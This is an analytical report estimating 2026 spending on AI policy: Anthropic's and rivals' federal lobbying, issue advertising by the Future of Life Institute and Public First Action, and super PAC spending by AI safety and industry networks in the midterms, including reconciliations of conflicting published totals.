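Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Nearly $2 million of the 2026 spending was in April to June. OpenAI spent $1.2 million in the same three months, its highest quarterly total to that point, while Microsoft spent $2.69 million, Google $3.57 million and Meta $5.99 million.

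The Washington Examiner reports that Anthropic spent just over $5.1 million on lobbying from 2023 to 2025. That total can't come from the same count as Axios' figure of $3.1 million for 2025.

The Washington Examiner's quarterly figures imply that Anthropic spent at most about $1.4 million in 2024, less than the roughly $1.8 million left after subtracting the Examiner's $210,000 for 2023 and Axios' $3.1 million for 2025 from the total. The Examiner reports that Anthropic spent $180,000 in the first quarter of 2024, and that its spending rose every quarter until it reached $1.18 million in the third quarter of 2025, then dipped to $1.1 million. (The article calls these monthly figures, but they make sense only as quarterly ones.) The last two quarters of 2025 would account for $2.28 million of that year's $3.1 million, leaving $820,000 for the first half. Since spending was still rising, it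 must have been below $410,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and in every quarter of 2024.

The most likely explanation is that the $5.1 million also counts fees to outside firms twice. The Washington Examiner reports that Anthropic had paid nearly $1 million to two Republican-founded firms, Aquia Group and Continental Strategy, and about $250,000 to Tower 19, which has ties to Democrats. Anthropic's own reports should already include those fees. Subtracting them from the $5.1 million leaves about $3.9 million for the three years, which fits Axios' figure for 2025 much better. This is an inference from the published totals, and Anthropic's original reports could disprove it.

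Only some of Anthropic's spending could count as lobbying for AI safety. Axios names six subjects from its disclosures for April to June 2026:

- export controls
- cybersecurity
- AI safety standards
- purchasing by the Defense Department
- funding for the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department AI programme
- AI in health care

An equal share for safety standards would be about $330,000. Adding export controls and cybersecurity would bring the total to about $1 million. Axios' list isn't complete, so the shares could be smaller.

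Export controls are the hardest of the six to classify. AI safety groups commonly seek to limit sales of advanced chips to rival countries, and the Alliance for Secure AI Action lobbied on several bills that would do so. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic itself, and its models went offline while the company tried to negotiate. Anthropic could report lobbying to get its models back online under the same heading, even though that would be ordinary commercial lobbying.

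Even "AI safety standards" identifies only the subject of the lobbying, not the position taken. Axios found that all the major AI laboratories were following government safety standards closely. Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium is better evidence that it wanted regulation. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, interpreted that record differently, accusing the company of using fear to get rules that would suit it and hurt startups. Anthropic also had commercial ties to the government it was lobbying, including a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

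Both motives could be real, and lobbying reports don't contain enough information to distinguish them. Anthropic's full total should therefore appear on its own line, with a note that perhaps a sixth to a half of the latest quarter's spending went to safety-related subjects.

Meta's larger total has even less to do with catastrophic risk. Its lobbyists worked on online child safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy infrastructure, among other subjects. The subjects OpenAI disclosed included copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy.

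### The rest of the AI lobby

Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's analysis of their reports. The safety groups' estimated $1.7 million is just over 1% of that, but the comparison is very rough. Bloomberg Government counted the full amount in any report that mentioned one of its keywords, which included "autonomous vehicles", "GPU" and "big data". It also left out lobbying by companies' own staff, so the $130 million excludes much of what Meta and Google spent.

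Counts of lobbyists also cover more than AI safety. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that 3,570 federal lobbyists, or 26% of the total, worked on AI in 2025, up from 2,210 in 2023. Most of them also worked on other issues. Some of the growth had little to do with safety laws or preemption. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) found that the number of lobbyists who named data centres in their reports rose from 78 to 406 over the same period.

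This total also includes groups that didn't want the same thing as the AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, partly to protect musicians' copyright from AI developers. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, paid its outside lobbyists about as much, even after more than tripling its spending in a year.

Some influence work doesn't appear in lobbying reports. TurbineOne, a defence AI company, uses the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners for advice on its messaging, but the firm isn't registered to lobby for it, so the fees stay private. If a safety group bought similar advice, the cost would appear only in the general expenses on its tax return.

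## How much goes into advertising about AI policy rather than candidates?

In 2026, two groups announced campaigns that could together spend more than $15 million on issue advertising about AI. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend up to $8 million, and Public First Action more than $7 million. Neither figure comes from an official filing, and actual spending may be much lower. Still, either campaign could easily cost more than the estimated $1.7 million that all the safety groups together spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

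Issue advertising often leaves no official record because the FEC's reporting rules depend on whether an ad names a federal candidate. The Center for Public Integrity described an older example: a 501(c)(4) group called Public Notice ran television spots attacking government spending. The spots named no federal candidate, so the group didn't have to report them to the FEC, whatever they cost.

The AI industry uses the same arrangement. According to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), the super PAC Leading the Future works on elections while its nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, runs issue advertisements. The nonprofit's spending is just as hard to trace.

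### Protect What's Human

The Future of Life Institute launched its Protect What's Human campaign on 9 February 2026. According to the press release, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026), the campaign "could spend up to $8 million", starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The institute promised an initial "six to seven figure investment in each state".

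The two advertisements, "Wisdom" and "Hands", show children playing guitar, farmers in wheat fields and carpenters at work. Their argument is that tools have always made people more capable but never replaced them. One ends with "Protect what's human, regulate AI." All five states elect a senator in 2026, but published descriptions of the ads mention no candidates.

Cardinal & Pine, a North Carolina news site, reported in March that the institute was spending $1.2 million in the state on television, streaming and online advertisements. Figures for the other four states and a final total for the campaign are missing.

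The Future of Life Institute most likely paid for the advertisements itself. Combs reported in *'Protect what's human'* that the institute funds the campaign, and the institute's home page lists the campaign as one of its projects. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* describes the institute as a 501(c)(3) charity with 2021 expenses of about $16.1 million, so an $8 million campaign would equal about half a year's spending at that level. Longterm Wiki also names a 501(c)(4) arm, Future of Life Action and Research, but an automated check on the same site marked that claim "unverifiable". There is no evidence that this arm paid for the advertisements.

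Which organisation paid matters because a charity that has chosen the expenditure test can spend at most $250,000 a year on urging the public to lobby. If the institute has chosen that test and its North Carolina advertisements count as lobbying, their $1.2 million cost is nearly five times the limit. The institute could reasonably treat the advertisements as public education, since "regulate AI" doesn't refer to a specific bill. But several of the five states were considering AI laws, according to the press release, so others could reasonably call the advertisements lobbying.

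Almost none of the advertising cost can have appeared in federal lobbying reports. Congress.wiki lists the institute's federal lobbying total as about $450,000 through March 2026. That is well under half the cost of the North Carolina advertisements alone, and it seems to cover a law firm's fees rather than airtime. The five states' lobbying registers could contain part of the cost, but those figures are also missing.

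The Future of Life Institute's 2024 newspaper advertisement for SB 1047 is a much clearer case of lobbying. The institute addressed it to Governor Newsom and told him to "Sign SB1047 today." The advertisement also carried the line "Paid for by the Future of Life Institute". Its cost is missing, but any payment the institute reported in California should be in its filing for July to September, because the advertisement must have run between the bill's passage in late August and the veto on 29 September.

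### How "up to $8 million" became $8 million

News coverage dropped the words "up to" within a day of the launch. On 10 February, Combs reported, "An $8 million advertising blitz has been launched". Cardinal & Pine wrote of an "$8 million ad campaign" and an "$8 million total effort". In March, TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*, a story based on AFP reporting, also called it an $8 million advertising campaign and linked it to voters in the five states.

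The original statement was less specific than any of these. It gave $8 million as the maximum for a campaign to "engage" Americans, which could include events, staff and polling as well as advertising. The campaign was also only "starting" in the five states, so part of the money may have been meant for other states.

It is normal for campaigns to announce budgets and for reporters to put the number in a headline. But a compiler who found only the later stories would record the $8 million as money spent on advertising in five states. Seeing the same figure in several outlets would seem to confirm it, though all of them probably trace back to one press release.

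Actual advertising can be much smaller than an announced budget. TechNet's *AI for America is a $25 million initiative* announced a technology industry campaign to promote the benefits of AI. The initiative's first advertising campaign was "six-figure", meaning it cost less than $1 million, or under 4% of the $25 million. The announcement doesn't cover later spending, which may have been far higher.

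### Public First Action's advertisements

Public First Action launched its first advertisement in Tennessee on 12 February 2026, three days after the institute's campaign began. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) described it as supporting two of Senator Marsha Blackburn's bills, the Kids Online Safety Act and the TRUMP America AI Act. The second would write into law the president's call for a national AI framework. Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* described the same effort as a campaign to support Blackburn herself, who was running for governor of Tennessee.

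Under either description, the advertisement would not normally appear in FEC records, even if Public First Action had run it the day before the Tennessee primary, because a candidate for governor isn't a federal candidate. State election law might have required a report if the advertisement asked people to vote for Blackburn, but praise for her bills is less likely to require one.

Public First Action didn't tell Birnbaum what the advertisements cost, and its finances give only a loose upper limit. The group said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, and Brad Carson said in mid-April that it had more than $50 million in cash, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). If both statements are accurate, the group had paid out less than $30 million by mid-April, including its transfers to super PACs.

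The group did give a figure for the advertisements in its July campaign aimed at conservatives: more than $7 million. The Washington Examiner names the four Republicans they feature: Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody, and Representative Byron Donalds. The reporting rules affect each of them differently:

- Hawley isn't up for election in 2026, so advertisements about him generally don't have to be reported to the FEC.
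- Donalds is running for governor of Florida, so the same applies to him.
- Moody is running for the Senate. Florida's primary was on 18 August, so a television advertisement that named her and reached Florida voters became reportable on 19 July, two days after the campaign was in the news.
- Cotton is also running for the Senate, but his primary was in March. For him, the reporting period began on 4 September, 60 days before the general election.

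FEC records might therefore show only some of the $7 million, even if all four advertisements use almost the same script. Searching by politician can also mislead, because both networks have paid to promote Donalds. Axios reported in February that Leading the Future was putting $5 million towards his run for governor.

Americans for Responsible Innovation has also run issue advertisements. In Massachusetts, it asked voters to call Representative Lori Trahan and oppose her planned bill to override many state AI laws, according to the group's announcement by MacKenzie. Because this clearly asks the public to lobby, whether the group's federal lobbying total includes the cost depends on its choice of accounting method.

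| Campaign | Date | Best available figure | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, SB 1047 newspaper advertisement | August or September 2024 | Missing | |
| Future of Life Institute, Protect What's Human | From February 2026 | Up to $8 million | Announced ceiling; includes a reported $1.2 million for North Carolina |
| Public First Action, Blackburn advertisements | From February 2026 | Missing | |
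| Public First Action, conservative campaign | From July 2026 | More than $7 million | Announced advertising; some may count as election spending |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, Trahan advertisements | Missing | Missing | |

### Three ways to estimate the cost

**Online advertising libraries** are public databases in which platforms list political advertisements and what sponsors paid for them. Fortune (2024) used Meta's library to find that Elon Musk's America PAC had spent about $1.4 million on Facebook and Instagram in under four months, including more than $251,000 in one week. The same search would show how much the Future of Life Institute spent on those two platforms. It would not cover television, radio, other companies' platforms or direct payments to influencers. Catalogues compiled by hand are also incomplete. Tech Oversight Project's *Elections 2026*, which lists industry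 advertisements, states that it can't include all digital ones.

**Commercial trackers** cover more media. AdImpact tallies political advertising on television, radio and digital platforms, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The newspaper used AdImpact's data to show that one super PAC had paid for nearly half the advertising supporting a Texas candidate. But trackers often estimate prices, and their full data is usually available only to paying clients.

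AI policy advertising is also hard to pick out in a tracker's data. The Texas Tribune found that most advertisements from AI super PACs don't mention AI, so a search for the term would miss them. The same search would turn up many product advertisements. Tech Brew (2026) cites an estimate by the measurement firm iSpot that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Microsoft spent $382.8 million on television advertisements promoting AI in 2025, nearly 48 times the institute's ceiling. Sorting by election doesn't help either. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic tracker, counted nearly $33 million of advertising in South Carolina's race for governor, but an advertisement with no candidate doesn't belong to any race.

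**Broadcasters' public files** are the closest of the three to a direct record of payment, and they would show which legal entity paid for Protect What's Human. Searching them is slow because it has to be done station by station, and they omit streaming services and websites. They may also omit some advertising about state laws, since the disclosure rule covers only national issues. One station might post the details of an advertisement saying "regulate AI", while another might decide that the same advertisement was aimed at state legislators and post nothing.

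Adding the three methods' totals would count some money more than once, because AdImpact's total already includes television and digital advertising. It is safer to add television spending from the public files to online spending from the ad libraries, then compare the sum with a tracker's total. Production costs and staff time would still be missing.

### An estimate for Protect What's Human

Without those records, the $1.2 million reported for North Carolina is the best starting point for estimating the campaign's first round in all five states.

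- **Lowest estimate: $1.6 million.** The institute promised at least six figures in each state. If it spent only $100,000 in each of the other four, they add $400,000.
- **In proportion to population: about $3.3 million.** North Carolina has about 11 million people, and the other four states have about 19 million between them. At the same cost per person, those four add about $2.1 million.
- **The same amount in every state: $6 million.** This is five times $1.2 million.
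- **The announced ceiling: $8 million.**

The estimate by population is the most believable. It gives Michigan about $1.1 million and Maine about $150,000, both within the promised range of six to seven figures. Spending the same amount in every state would mean paying as much to reach Maine's 1.4 million people as North Carolina's 11 million.

If the full $8 million went to the first five states, the four other than North Carolina would have received $6.8 million, more than three times as much per person as North Carolina. That could have happened if the institute cared most about a bill in one of them, or if airtime there was unusually expensive. But the institute probably held some of the money back for later rounds or other states, or never spent it.

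All these estimates depend on one local news report, published during the campaign, which may have given a budget instead of a final cost. Invoices in the public files of North Carolina's television stations provide a direct check. If they total more than $1.2 million, the estimate is too low, since the reported figure also covers streaming and online advertising. If they total only $300,000, the institute must have spent most of the money online or spent much less than it planned.

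## How much did AI safety committees spend on the 2026 elections?

The Public First network's super PACs had reported $23.3 million of independent expenditures in House and Senate races by 22 October 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, a tracker page based on FEC filings. More than half of that money supported one candidate, Alex Bores, who lost. Guardrails Alliance spent at least another $1.3 million. Public First puts its midterm spending much higher, at more than $63 million, according to a Bloomberg story that NDTV Profit carried after the election. Public records explain only part of the difference.

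Super PACs' post-election reports were due on 3 December. Filings released that night showed that President Trump's super PAC had spent $471 million, according to Political Wire's *Trump’s Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash* (2026). The equivalent figures for the AI safety committees are missing. Those figures would probably add more information about donors and running costs than about advertising, because super PACs must report election advertisements within a day or two. However, the $23.3 million leaves out the last 12 days of the campaign.

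### Public First and Guardrails Alliance

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with a strategy borrowed from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. The plan was to raise a very large sum, help friendly candidates in both parties and punish unfriendly ones. Public First launched months later to counter Leading the Future (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

Each network has one super PAC for each party. Brad Carson leads Public First's Democratic super PAC, Jobs and Democracy PAC, and Chris Stewart leads its Republican one, Defending Our Values PAC. The network's third super PAC, also called Public First, has mostly passed money to those two.

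Having two committees lets the network give different voters different messages. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that both networks ran advertisements that seemed to support or criticise Trump depending on the audience. In Texas, Public First's committees advertised for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred, and neither of the advertisements Koltai shows mentions AI. But in February the network planned advertisements about Senator Pete Ricketts's support for keeping AI chips away from China, as Birnbaum reported.

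Public First Action originally planned to back 30 to 50 candidates in state and federal races, according to *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026). After the election, Bloomberg counted 17 candidates for Congress whom the group had backed. Candidates for state office may account for some of the difference, but their number is missing.

Guardrails Alliance began work in June 2026, after many of the primaries, and has mainly opposed candidates whom the AI industry supports. It spent $1.2 million on its first general-election campaign, which ran digital, YouTube and streaming television advertisements against two Republicans, Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and one Democrat, Representative Jimmy Gomez in California. Leading the Future had backed all three, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026).

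Some Democrats warned that attacking members of their own party could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate AI (Curi 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). That worry is reasonable in a competitive district, but it doesn't apply to Gomez's race, where the opponent was Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist.

The $1.3 million figure for Guardrails Alliance comes from a UA.News summary of a TechCrunch report. It includes more than $1 million against Gomez and Flint and $300,000 for Gonzales-Torres, but nothing for the Arizona race. The group's super PAC and 501(c)(4) had together raised $11.7 million by mid-October, so its full spending could be several times higher.

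### Where the $23.3 million went

Citation Needed gives amounts for the network's eight largest targets. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an anonymous website opposed to AI money in politics, gives the other seven and covers filings until 22 June. The 15 amounts add up to $23.35 million, so close to Citation Needed's total that the list is probably complete up to 22 October.

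| Candidate | Race | Committee | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bores (Democrat) | New York, 12th district | Jobs and Democracy PAC | $13.2 million |
| Foushee (Democrat) | North Carolina, 4th district | Jobs and Democracy PAC | $1.6 million |
| De La Cruz (Republican) | Texas, 35th district | Defending Our Values PAC | $1.5 million |
| Maloy (Republican) | Utah, 3rd district | Defending Our Values PAC | $998,700 |
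| Marques (Republican) | Alabama, 2nd district | Defending Our Values PAC | $959,900 |
| Singer (Republican) | Florida, 25th district | Defending Our Values PAC | $857,400 |
| Hern (Republican) | Oklahoma, Senate | Defending Our Values PAC | $808,300 |
| Against Franzese (Republican) | Florida, 25th district | Defending Our Values PAC | $740,300 |
| Mealer (Republican) | Texas, 9th district | Defending Our Values PAC | $610,000 |
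| Poindexter (Democrat) | Ohio, 7th district | Jobs and Democracy PAC | $570,000 |
| Cowan (Republican) | Georgia, 11th district | Defending Our Values PAC | $490,000 |
| Allred (Democrat) | Texas, 33rd district | Jobs and Democracy PAC | $400,000 |
| Brooks (Democrat) | Pennsylvania, 7th district | Jobs and Democracy PAC | $263,000 |
| Ricketts (Republican) | Nebraska, Senate | Defending Our Values PAC | $251,000 |
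| Against Cain (Republican) | Texas, 9th district | Defending Our Values PAC | $98,000 |

The Democratic committee, Jobs and Democracy PAC, spent about $16 million of the total, and the Republican committee, Defending Our Values PAC, spent about $7.3 million. Excluding spending on Bores, the Republican committee spent more than twice as much as the Democratic one.

Nearly all of this money seems to have gone into primaries. The two rival networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, according to Sledge's analysis in The Intercept. UA.News reports that Leading the Future spent $27.38 million of this, which leaves $23.3 million for Public First, the same as its total for the whole cycle up to 22 October. These counts all rely on FEC filings, so their agreement makes an arithmetic error unlikely but can't rule out a missing filing.

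Spending slowed sharply after June. In July, Citation Needed's *Networks* page put the Public First network's spending at $20.8 million. The network had spent roughly $2.5 million more by late October, which matches the amounts it spent supporting Marques and Singer and opposing Franzese. Its total spending for Democrats didn't change.

Jobs and Democracy PAC reported spending about $1 million against Jesse Jackson Jr., a House candidate in Illinois, then amended every item to zero in March. Adding up the original notices would therefore overstate the network's spending by that amount.

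### New York's 12th district

The district covers the middle of Manhattan and is so heavily Democratic that the primary was likely to decide who won the seat. Bores entered the race in October 2025, after Representative Jerry Nadler decided to retire. Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, soon began paying for ads against him. One early ad said that laws like New York's RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR story.

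The running totals show that Public First spent less than its rival until the last week.

| Reported by | For Bores, by Jobs and Democracy PAC | Against Bores, by Think Big |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | $0.5 million | $2.4 million |
| 1 June | $3.0 million | $4.1 million |
| 13 June | $5.7 million | $6.8 million |
| 19 June | $8.3 million | $8.1 million |
| 22 June, the day before the primary | $10.8 million | $8.1 million |
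| Final count | $13.2 million | $8.1 million |

The final amounts add up to $21.3 million, the same as The Intercept's figure for the race. However, Bloomberg and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) both reported that Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores. With $8.1 million on the other side, that would make the total about $23 million.

The extra $1.8 million may have come from a different committee. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, launched a super PAC called You Can Push Back, which had spent nearly $2 million supporting Bores by mid-June. Adding that to Public First's $13.2 million gives about $15 million, the published number, so a reporter may have credited all the AI-related support for Bores to Public First. Alternatively, Public First's own count may include polling or other costs that don't appear in its notices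 to the FEC.

The better figure for Jobs and Democracy PAC's independent expenditures is $13.2 million. The $15 million that Bloomberg and Stan reported is probably too high for that committee alone. The race drew about $23 million including Larsen's committee, or $21.3 million without it.

Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Public First lost its most expensive race, but the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation.

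### Why the published totals differ

Totals that count only the network's independent expenditures differ mostly because they cover spending up to different dates. Transformer found $3.56 million from "pro-safety" super PACs in filings up to April. In June, OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money, put the total for Public First's committees at $16.6 million, but that was just before the New York primary, when Jobs and Democracy PAC was reporting more than $1 million in spending at a time.

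The two networks' combined spending total changed substantially within a few days in June. The Los Angeles Times put it at more than $37 million on 21 June. OpenSecrets' figures add up to $40.1 million, and those in *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* to $45.2 million by 22 June.

The two largest totals measure something broader.

| Published total | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
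| $3.56 million | April | Safety super PACs' election spending |
| $16.6 million | Mid-June | Public First committees' spending on congressional races |
| $18.9 million | 22 June | The network's independent expenditures |
| $20.8 million | July | The network's independent expenditures |
| $23.3 million | 22 October | The network's independent expenditures |
| $48 million | 14 October | AI safety groups and individual donors together |
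| More than $63 million | November | Public First's midterm spending, by its own numbers |

Axios' $48 million figure comes from an analysis shared with the outlet before publication. It includes Guardrails Alliance and donations from individuals, such as researchers at OpenAI and Redwood. Subtracting Public First's $23.3 million leaves $24.7 million for everyone else. About $13 million of that would come from individual donors and smaller groups if the analysis counted all $11.7 million that Guardrails Alliance had raised, and more if it counted only what the group had spent. Axios doesn't report whether the analysis used the amount raised or the amount spent, or whether it excluded donations that a super PAC later spent on advertisements.

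Axios's $48 million total covers many groups and donors, yet it is $15 million lower than the figure Public First gave for itself alone three weeks later. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* reports that both big networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly in the general election, so a burst of late advertising is unlikely to explain the difference. Public First's figure must include kinds of spending that Axios left out.

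### What could fill the $40 million gap?

The $63 million that Public First claims is about $40 million more than the $23.3 million in FEC data. Late or overlooked independent expenditures can't explain all of the difference. Molly White, who runs the Citation Needed tracker, counted $79 million from all AI super PACs in House and Senate races, as Stan reported just after the election. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million of that in primaries and, according to a WIRED report that Stan cites, about $10 million in the general election. That leaves less than $42 million for all other AI super PACs. Even if Public First had spent all of it, at least $21 million of its $63 million would have gone to something else.

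Much of the spending also appears to have happened outside the super PACs. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group, said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, but Koltai found that it had given only $24.3 million to its three super PACs. Individual donors had given them several million dollars more.

Several expenses could account for part of the gap:

- **Issue advertising.** Public First Action's July campaign aimed at conservatives had an announced budget of $15 million. The group's advertisements for Senator Marsha Blackburn cost a six-figure sum, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*.
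- **Money for other committees.** UA.News reports a $3 million transfer to a committee supporting Scott Wiener. Public First Action also gave $500,000 to Abundant Future, a super PAC that opposed Saikat Chakrabarti in Wiener's district. The $3 million may include this gift.
- **Candidates who don't appear in the network's FEC data.** Bloomberg credits Public First with helping to elect Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote that state's AI law, but he isn't among the 13 candidates its super PACs had supported by 22 October. At least four of the 17 candidates in Bloomberg's count must have received help later or through another channel.
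- **Staff, polling and state races.** Figures for all of these are missing.

Even if Public First Action spent the full $15 million it announced for the conservative campaign, the campaign, the gifts to other committees and the Blackburn advertisements would total less than $20 million. At least $20 million of the gap therefore has no public explanation.

Issue advertising is the most likely explanation for much of the rest. Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million, according to Koltai, and barred the group from spending the money on elections, according to Sledge. The group could still spend it on advertisements about AI policy that featured friendly politicians, and then include those advertisements in its account of the midterms. The gap is also about $40 million, but that may be a coincidence, and no filing connects it to the gift.

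Public First also has a reason to publish a large number. White told NPR that these super PACs are largely trying to send a message to other candidates. A total of $63 million makes that message stronger than $23 million would. The larger figure may be accurate, but given this incentive, it shouldn't replace the FEC total or be listed beside other groups' independent expenditures as if it measured the same thing.

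### How much did the other side spend?

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to Bloomberg. Its reported spending on primaries and the general election accounts for only about $37 million of that. Some of the rest went to state politics, including more than $2 million for advertisements supporting Byron Donalds in Florida's race for governor.

Leading the Future outspent Public First by about $14 million on congressional races, according to FEC-based counts. Comparing each network's broadest figure instead puts Public First ahead by about $9 million.

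Leading the Future had announced $140 million in commitments, but much of that money never reached the campaign. Greg Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. The network finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank.

AI super PACs also became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races by late October, and linked this to public anger about data centres and jobs. The largest exception came late in the campaign, when two committees linked to Leading the Future put $4.8 million into Republican Darline Graham's Senate race in South Carolina, which she lost.

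Meta's spending is harder to compare because its committees work mostly on state elections, which FEC records don't cover. By 22 June, Forge the Future in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois had together spent $1.9 million. Two other Meta committees held $45 million and $20 million but hadn't begun to spend it. Meta and Google were also funding a committee for California legislative races. Final figures for these committees are missing, so Meta's total could be anywhere from a few million dollars to more than either AI network spent.

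Fairshake spent $166 million, about seven times Public First's independent expenditures and more than two and a half times the $63 million Public First claims. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. Outside groups spent $777.4 million on congressional primaries in 2026, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), so Public First's share was about 3%. However, Public First concentrated its money in a few races, and $13.2 million is a very large amount for one House primary.

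### Did the candidates they backed win?

Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, and ten of them won, including Wiener, Rutinel and Valerie Foushee. Leading the Future backed 48. At the time of Bloomberg's report, 41 of those had won and two races were undecided. Gomez and Flint, the two candidates Guardrails Alliance spent the most against, both lost.

These results are weak evidence of what the money achieved. Leading the Future's higher success rate is partly due to its choice of safe seats, and a Democratic wave affected many races regardless of AI groups' spending. PaidForPolitics found that 54% of all outside money in primaries backed the eventual nominee, so even a group with no influence could expect to pick many winners. In Florida's 25th district, Public First spent about $1.6 million supporting Scott Singer and opposing a Republican rival. Singer won the nomination but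 lost the general election to Jared Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future had supported.

Helping a candidate win does not guarantee their support on policy. Both networks paid to support Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, although they disagree about AI law. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Donalds, who later came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

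## Who gives the money, and how much of it can be traced?

About 85% of the money that the Public First network's super PACs had raised by 30 September 2026 came from donors whose names aren't public. It reached the super PACs through Public First Action, the network's 501(c)(4) group. Anthropic is the only donor publicly known to have given the group a specific sum. It gave on the condition that its money not be spent on elections, so if the group kept to that condition, the election money came from other donors.

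### What Public First Action says it has raised

Co-founder Brad Carson told the New York Times in February 2026 that the group had raised nearly $50 million, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. When Transformer asked in April whether Carson had meant the 501(c)(4) group or its super PACs, a spokesperson didn't answer.

On 30 June the group said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Bores lost his primary during those ten days, and Axios reported that the organisers attributed the surge to a backlash against the industry's super PACs. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing since its first $20 million, so the new money must have come from other donors, most of whom are anonymous. Named donors gave the three super PACs only $4.3 million in total up to the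 end of September, so more than $15 million of the ten-day total must have gone to the 501(c)(4) group.

Anthropic gave another $20 million in July. If the June figure was accurate and didn't already include a pledge for that gift, the group had raised at least $100 million by then. This report has no later total from the group.

The three super PACs, however, held only about $2.1 million between them at the end of June, while Leading the Future held $31.5 million. Axios concluded from their FEC filings that safety groups were far behind the industry in fundraising. That was true of the super PACs, but the Public First network seems to have kept most of its money in the 501(c)(4) group, whose balance doesn't appear in those filings.

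### The condition on Anthropic's gifts

Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift on 12 February and wrote that the money would support public education about AI and promote safeguards. The announcement didn't mention any restriction on election spending, and reporters assumed that the money was for campaigns. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that the company would spend it "to back U.S. political candidates". The headline of Birnbaum's article also described a pledge to candidates.

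The condition became public in April, after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections". Because Anthropic had done business with the Pentagon, the condition may have been partly a legal precaution.

Transformer, which had made the same assumption as other outlets, argued that the confusion probably helped Public First, because donors and politicians who thought Anthropic was paying for campaigns would have seen the network as a credible match for Leading the Future. Transformer suggested that the network might be a "paper tiger" without that money. The network's later spending makes that description look too harsh, but in April its super PACs had disclosed only $3.48 million.

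In a statement dated 21 July, Anthropic confirmed the second $20 million gift, for a total of $40 million. The statement says the group can't use either gift to influence the election of any candidate for "federal, state, or local office". NDTV's *AI Firm Anthropic Donates $20 Million To Support AI Regulation Lobbying*, a copy of a Reuters story, gives the same sums and terms.

The restriction described in July is broader than the one described in April, which mentioned only federal elections. The difference could affect the group's advertisements about Marsha Blackburn, a candidate for governor. Anthropic's money could have paid for an advertisement asking people to vote for her under the April wording, but not under the July wording. The spokesperson may have given an incomplete description in April, and there is no evidence of whose money paid for the Blackburn advertisements.

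### Can the gifts free other money for elections?

Under Anthropic's condition, the group can still spend the gifts on lobbying, polling, staff and issue advertising. Some of that work can help a politician. Transformer cites a Public First Action campaign that said "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and told voters to call him about AI safeguards. Because the advertisement didn't tell people how to vote, it doesn't necessarily count as political activity under IRS rules.

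The gifts could also free up other donors' money. For example, if Public First Action had planned to spend $10 million from other donors on staff and issue advertising, it could use Anthropic's gift for that work and give the $10 million to a super PAC.

The tax rules make such a gift even more useful, because elections can't be a 501(c)(4) group's primary activity. By the end of September, Public First Action had given its super PACs $24.3 million. To give that much while keeping election spending to the customary 49% of its total, a group would have to spend at least $25.3 million on other work, all of which Anthropic's $40 million could cover.

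This doesn't prove that the gifts freed any money. By its own figures, the group had raised about $60 million from other donors, enough to pay for the super PACs and $25.3 million of other work. Its 2026 tax return should provide better evidence, because it will show both total and election spending. Assuming the group spent all $40 million from Anthropic that year, a reader could subtract that amount from the total. If elections made up more than half of the rest, the group needed Anthropic's money to stay within the customary limit.

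### The named donors

Sixteen people and one organisation had given directly to the network's super PACs by 30 September. The table combines each donor's gifts to the three committees, using Transformer's pages on Public First, Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC.

| Donor | Employer in the filings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Lofgren | Anthropic | $1,004,900 |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | $1,000,000 |
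| Jan Leike | Anthropic | $600,000 |
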